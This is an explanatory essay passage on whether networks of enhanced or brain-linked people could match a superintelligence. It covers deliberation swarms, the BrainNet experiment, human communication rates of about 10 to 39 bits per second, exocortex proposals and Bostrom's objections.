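Rosenberg argues that the method may be a path to collective superintelligence, which he describes as solving problems better than any individual member can. A group that beat each of its 35 members at an IQ test would meet this description but fall far short of Bostrom's definition.

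The swarm reduces the time people spend waiting to speak, but it doesn't increase how much anyone can take in. With 14 groups of seven, each participant hears one conversation in full and only a summary of the other 13. That may be enough for choosing a plan, but a physicist trying to follow a colleague's new theory needs the details that a summary leaves out.

The method also raises a legal question because it needs language models that understand a conversation well enough to continue it. A model that can summarize a debate between physicists might be close to the threshold in the American bill.

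### A few bits between brains

Connecting brains directly could in theory avoid the work of putting thoughts into words. In 2019 Linxing Jiang, Rajesh Rao and colleagues published an experiment called BrainNet, in which three people played a simple version of Tetris together. The *receiver* had to decide whether to rotate a falling block but couldn't see the gap it had to fit. Two *senders* could see the gap but couldn't move the block.

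Each sender answered yes or no by looking at one of two lights that flickered at different rates. Electrodes on the scalp detected which light the sender was looking at, because the visual part of the brain responds at the light's flicker rate. A magnetic coil then stimulated the receiver's brain, producing an illusory flash of light for "rotate" and no flash for "don't". After the receiver decided, the senders saw the result and had one chance to correct it.

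Five groups of three people were right in 81% of trials on average, compared with 50% expected from guessing. When the experimenters corrupted one sender's messages, receivers learned to trust the other sender.

A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Each of BrainNet's two senders could send one bit in each of two rounds, so at most four bits could reach the receiver in a trial. Because the answers were sometimes wrong, the receiver's final choice reflected only about 0.3 bits of information about the correct move, less than a sender could have conveyed by saying "rotate it".

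BrainNet shows that information can pass from one brain to another without speech or movement. The senders and the receiver had agreed beforehand what a flash meant, so it doesn't show that a thought can be sent this way.

### How fast people communicate

Christophe Coupé and colleagues reported in 2019 that speakers of 17 languages convey about 39 bits per second on average. Languages spoken with more syllables per second tend to convey less information per syllable, so their information rates are similar.

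People seem to make decisions at a comparable rate. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain-computer interfaces, discusses a survey by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of tasks that include typing, movement, perception and memory. In all of them, people process the information that affects the outcome at roughly 10 bits per second. For example, a very fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second, and each character of English text carries only about one bit because the context makes most letters easy to predict.

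The figure for speech is higher partly because Coupé and colleagues estimated how predictable each syllable was from only the syllable before it. A listener who follows the meaning can predict much more, so less of what they hear is new to them.

If people produce decisions at about 10 bits per second however they express them, a faster connection won't help them express decisions much faster. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* recounts Zheng and Meister's half-joking suggestion that typing through a Neuralink implant with a huge number of channels may eventually be about as fast as making a phone call.

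But all these measurements come from people using their natural bodies to do fixed tasks. They also count only what affects the outcome, not the brain activity that produced it. The two halves of a typist's brain presumably exchange far more than 10 bits per second to produce typing at that rate. A link that carried this internal activity would do something quite different from sending messages quickly.

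### Merging minds

Kaj Sotala and Harri Valpola argued in 2012 that such a link could join several people into one mind. They noted that an ordinary brain already consists of two halves joined by about 200 million nerve fibers, and that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, seems to process very different kinds of information in much the same way. An artificial extension that worked like cortex, which they call an *exocortex*, might therefore integrate with the rest of the brain.

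Areas of the cortex learn to exchange information as people grow up and practice new skills. Sotala and Valpola expect a brain to learn to use an exocortex in the same gradual way. Once two people each had one, engineers could connect the exocortices. The two brains could then slowly learn to share memories and skills, so colleagues would not have to explain what they could both remember directly.

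The boundary between a group and a single mind is less clear than it looks. One commenter under *AGIs as collectives* suggested a test for computers: cut all the cables between two sets of machines and see whether each set can still pursue goals on its own. Surgeons have done something similar to treat severe epilepsy, cutting the bundle of nerve fibers between the halves of the brain. Each half can still respond to instructions, sometimes without the other half knowing why. By the commenter's test, an ordinary brain might count as two minds working very closely together.

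In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom doubts that bandwidth is the bottleneck, since the eye already sends the brain nearly ten million bits per second. The hard part is making sense of the information, and a faster input wouldn't speed that up unless the rest of the brain improved too. Each brain also learns to store concepts in its own way. Computers can exchange files because they use the same formats, but a pattern of activity that means "gravity" in one person would mean nothing if a machine copied it into another.

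Bostrom argues that if a brain could learn to interpret the new signals, as a baby's brain learns to interpret signals from its eyes, you could display the same information on a screen and avoid the surgery.

This answer works better for receiving information than for sending it. People can take in a great deal through their eyes, but they can't send information out nearly as fast. An implant that read a physicist's brain activity in detail might change that, and a colleague could then try to learn what the patterns meant, on a screen or through their own implant. How long that would take is unknown. A child takes years to learn to understand other people's words, even though everybody uses the same ones.

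In a larger network without a common format, the number of codes to learn would again grow faster than the number of people. If 1,000 people each had to learn everyone else's patterns, there would be 999,000 codes to learn, two for each pair. An exocortex could perhaps translate each person's patterns into a shared format, which would require only one translation per person. But somebody would have to design that format, and nobody knows whether different brains' concepts match closely enough to make one possible.

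The nearest natural example of linked brains is the Canadian twins Krista and Tatiana Hogan, who were born in 2006 with their heads joined and a bridge of tissue between their brains. Their family says that each can sense some of what the other sees and feels. If so, two brains can share sensations when they grow up connected. Adults who joined their brains at 30 would have to learn this much later in life, and they would also need to share theories, which is harder than sharing sensations.

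Merging could also make a group worse at catching its own mistakes. People who shared memories and intuitions all day would probably come to share blind spots too, and a thousand linked physicists might have little more variety in their thinking than a handful of independent ones.

### What would get faster

Networks of enhanced people look well able to reduce some coordination costs. Each person could cover more subjects, so projects would need fewer specialists and fewer handovers between them. Deliberation tools could shorten the wait for a chance to speak, and perhaps the wait for colleagues' results. If each round of publishing, reading and trying again took three months instead of a year, researchers could complete 160 rounds in a career instead of 40. This pace is possible only where the experiments take less than three months.

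Neurons in a network of enhanced people would be no faster than they are now. Bostrom notes that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a computer processor completes billions of steps. Linked or enhanced people would also still have to do serial work in order, though they might take larger steps. To match a superintelligence ten thousand times faster than a person, they would have to replace ten thousand ordinary steps with each one of theirs.

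No one has tested whether people can take steps anywhere near that large, because the studies of group intelligence include only people of ordinary ability. Direct links between adult brains are even less certain. So far they have carried answers to yes-or-no questions, and no experiment has shown that one adult can learn to understand another's ideas from brain activity alone.
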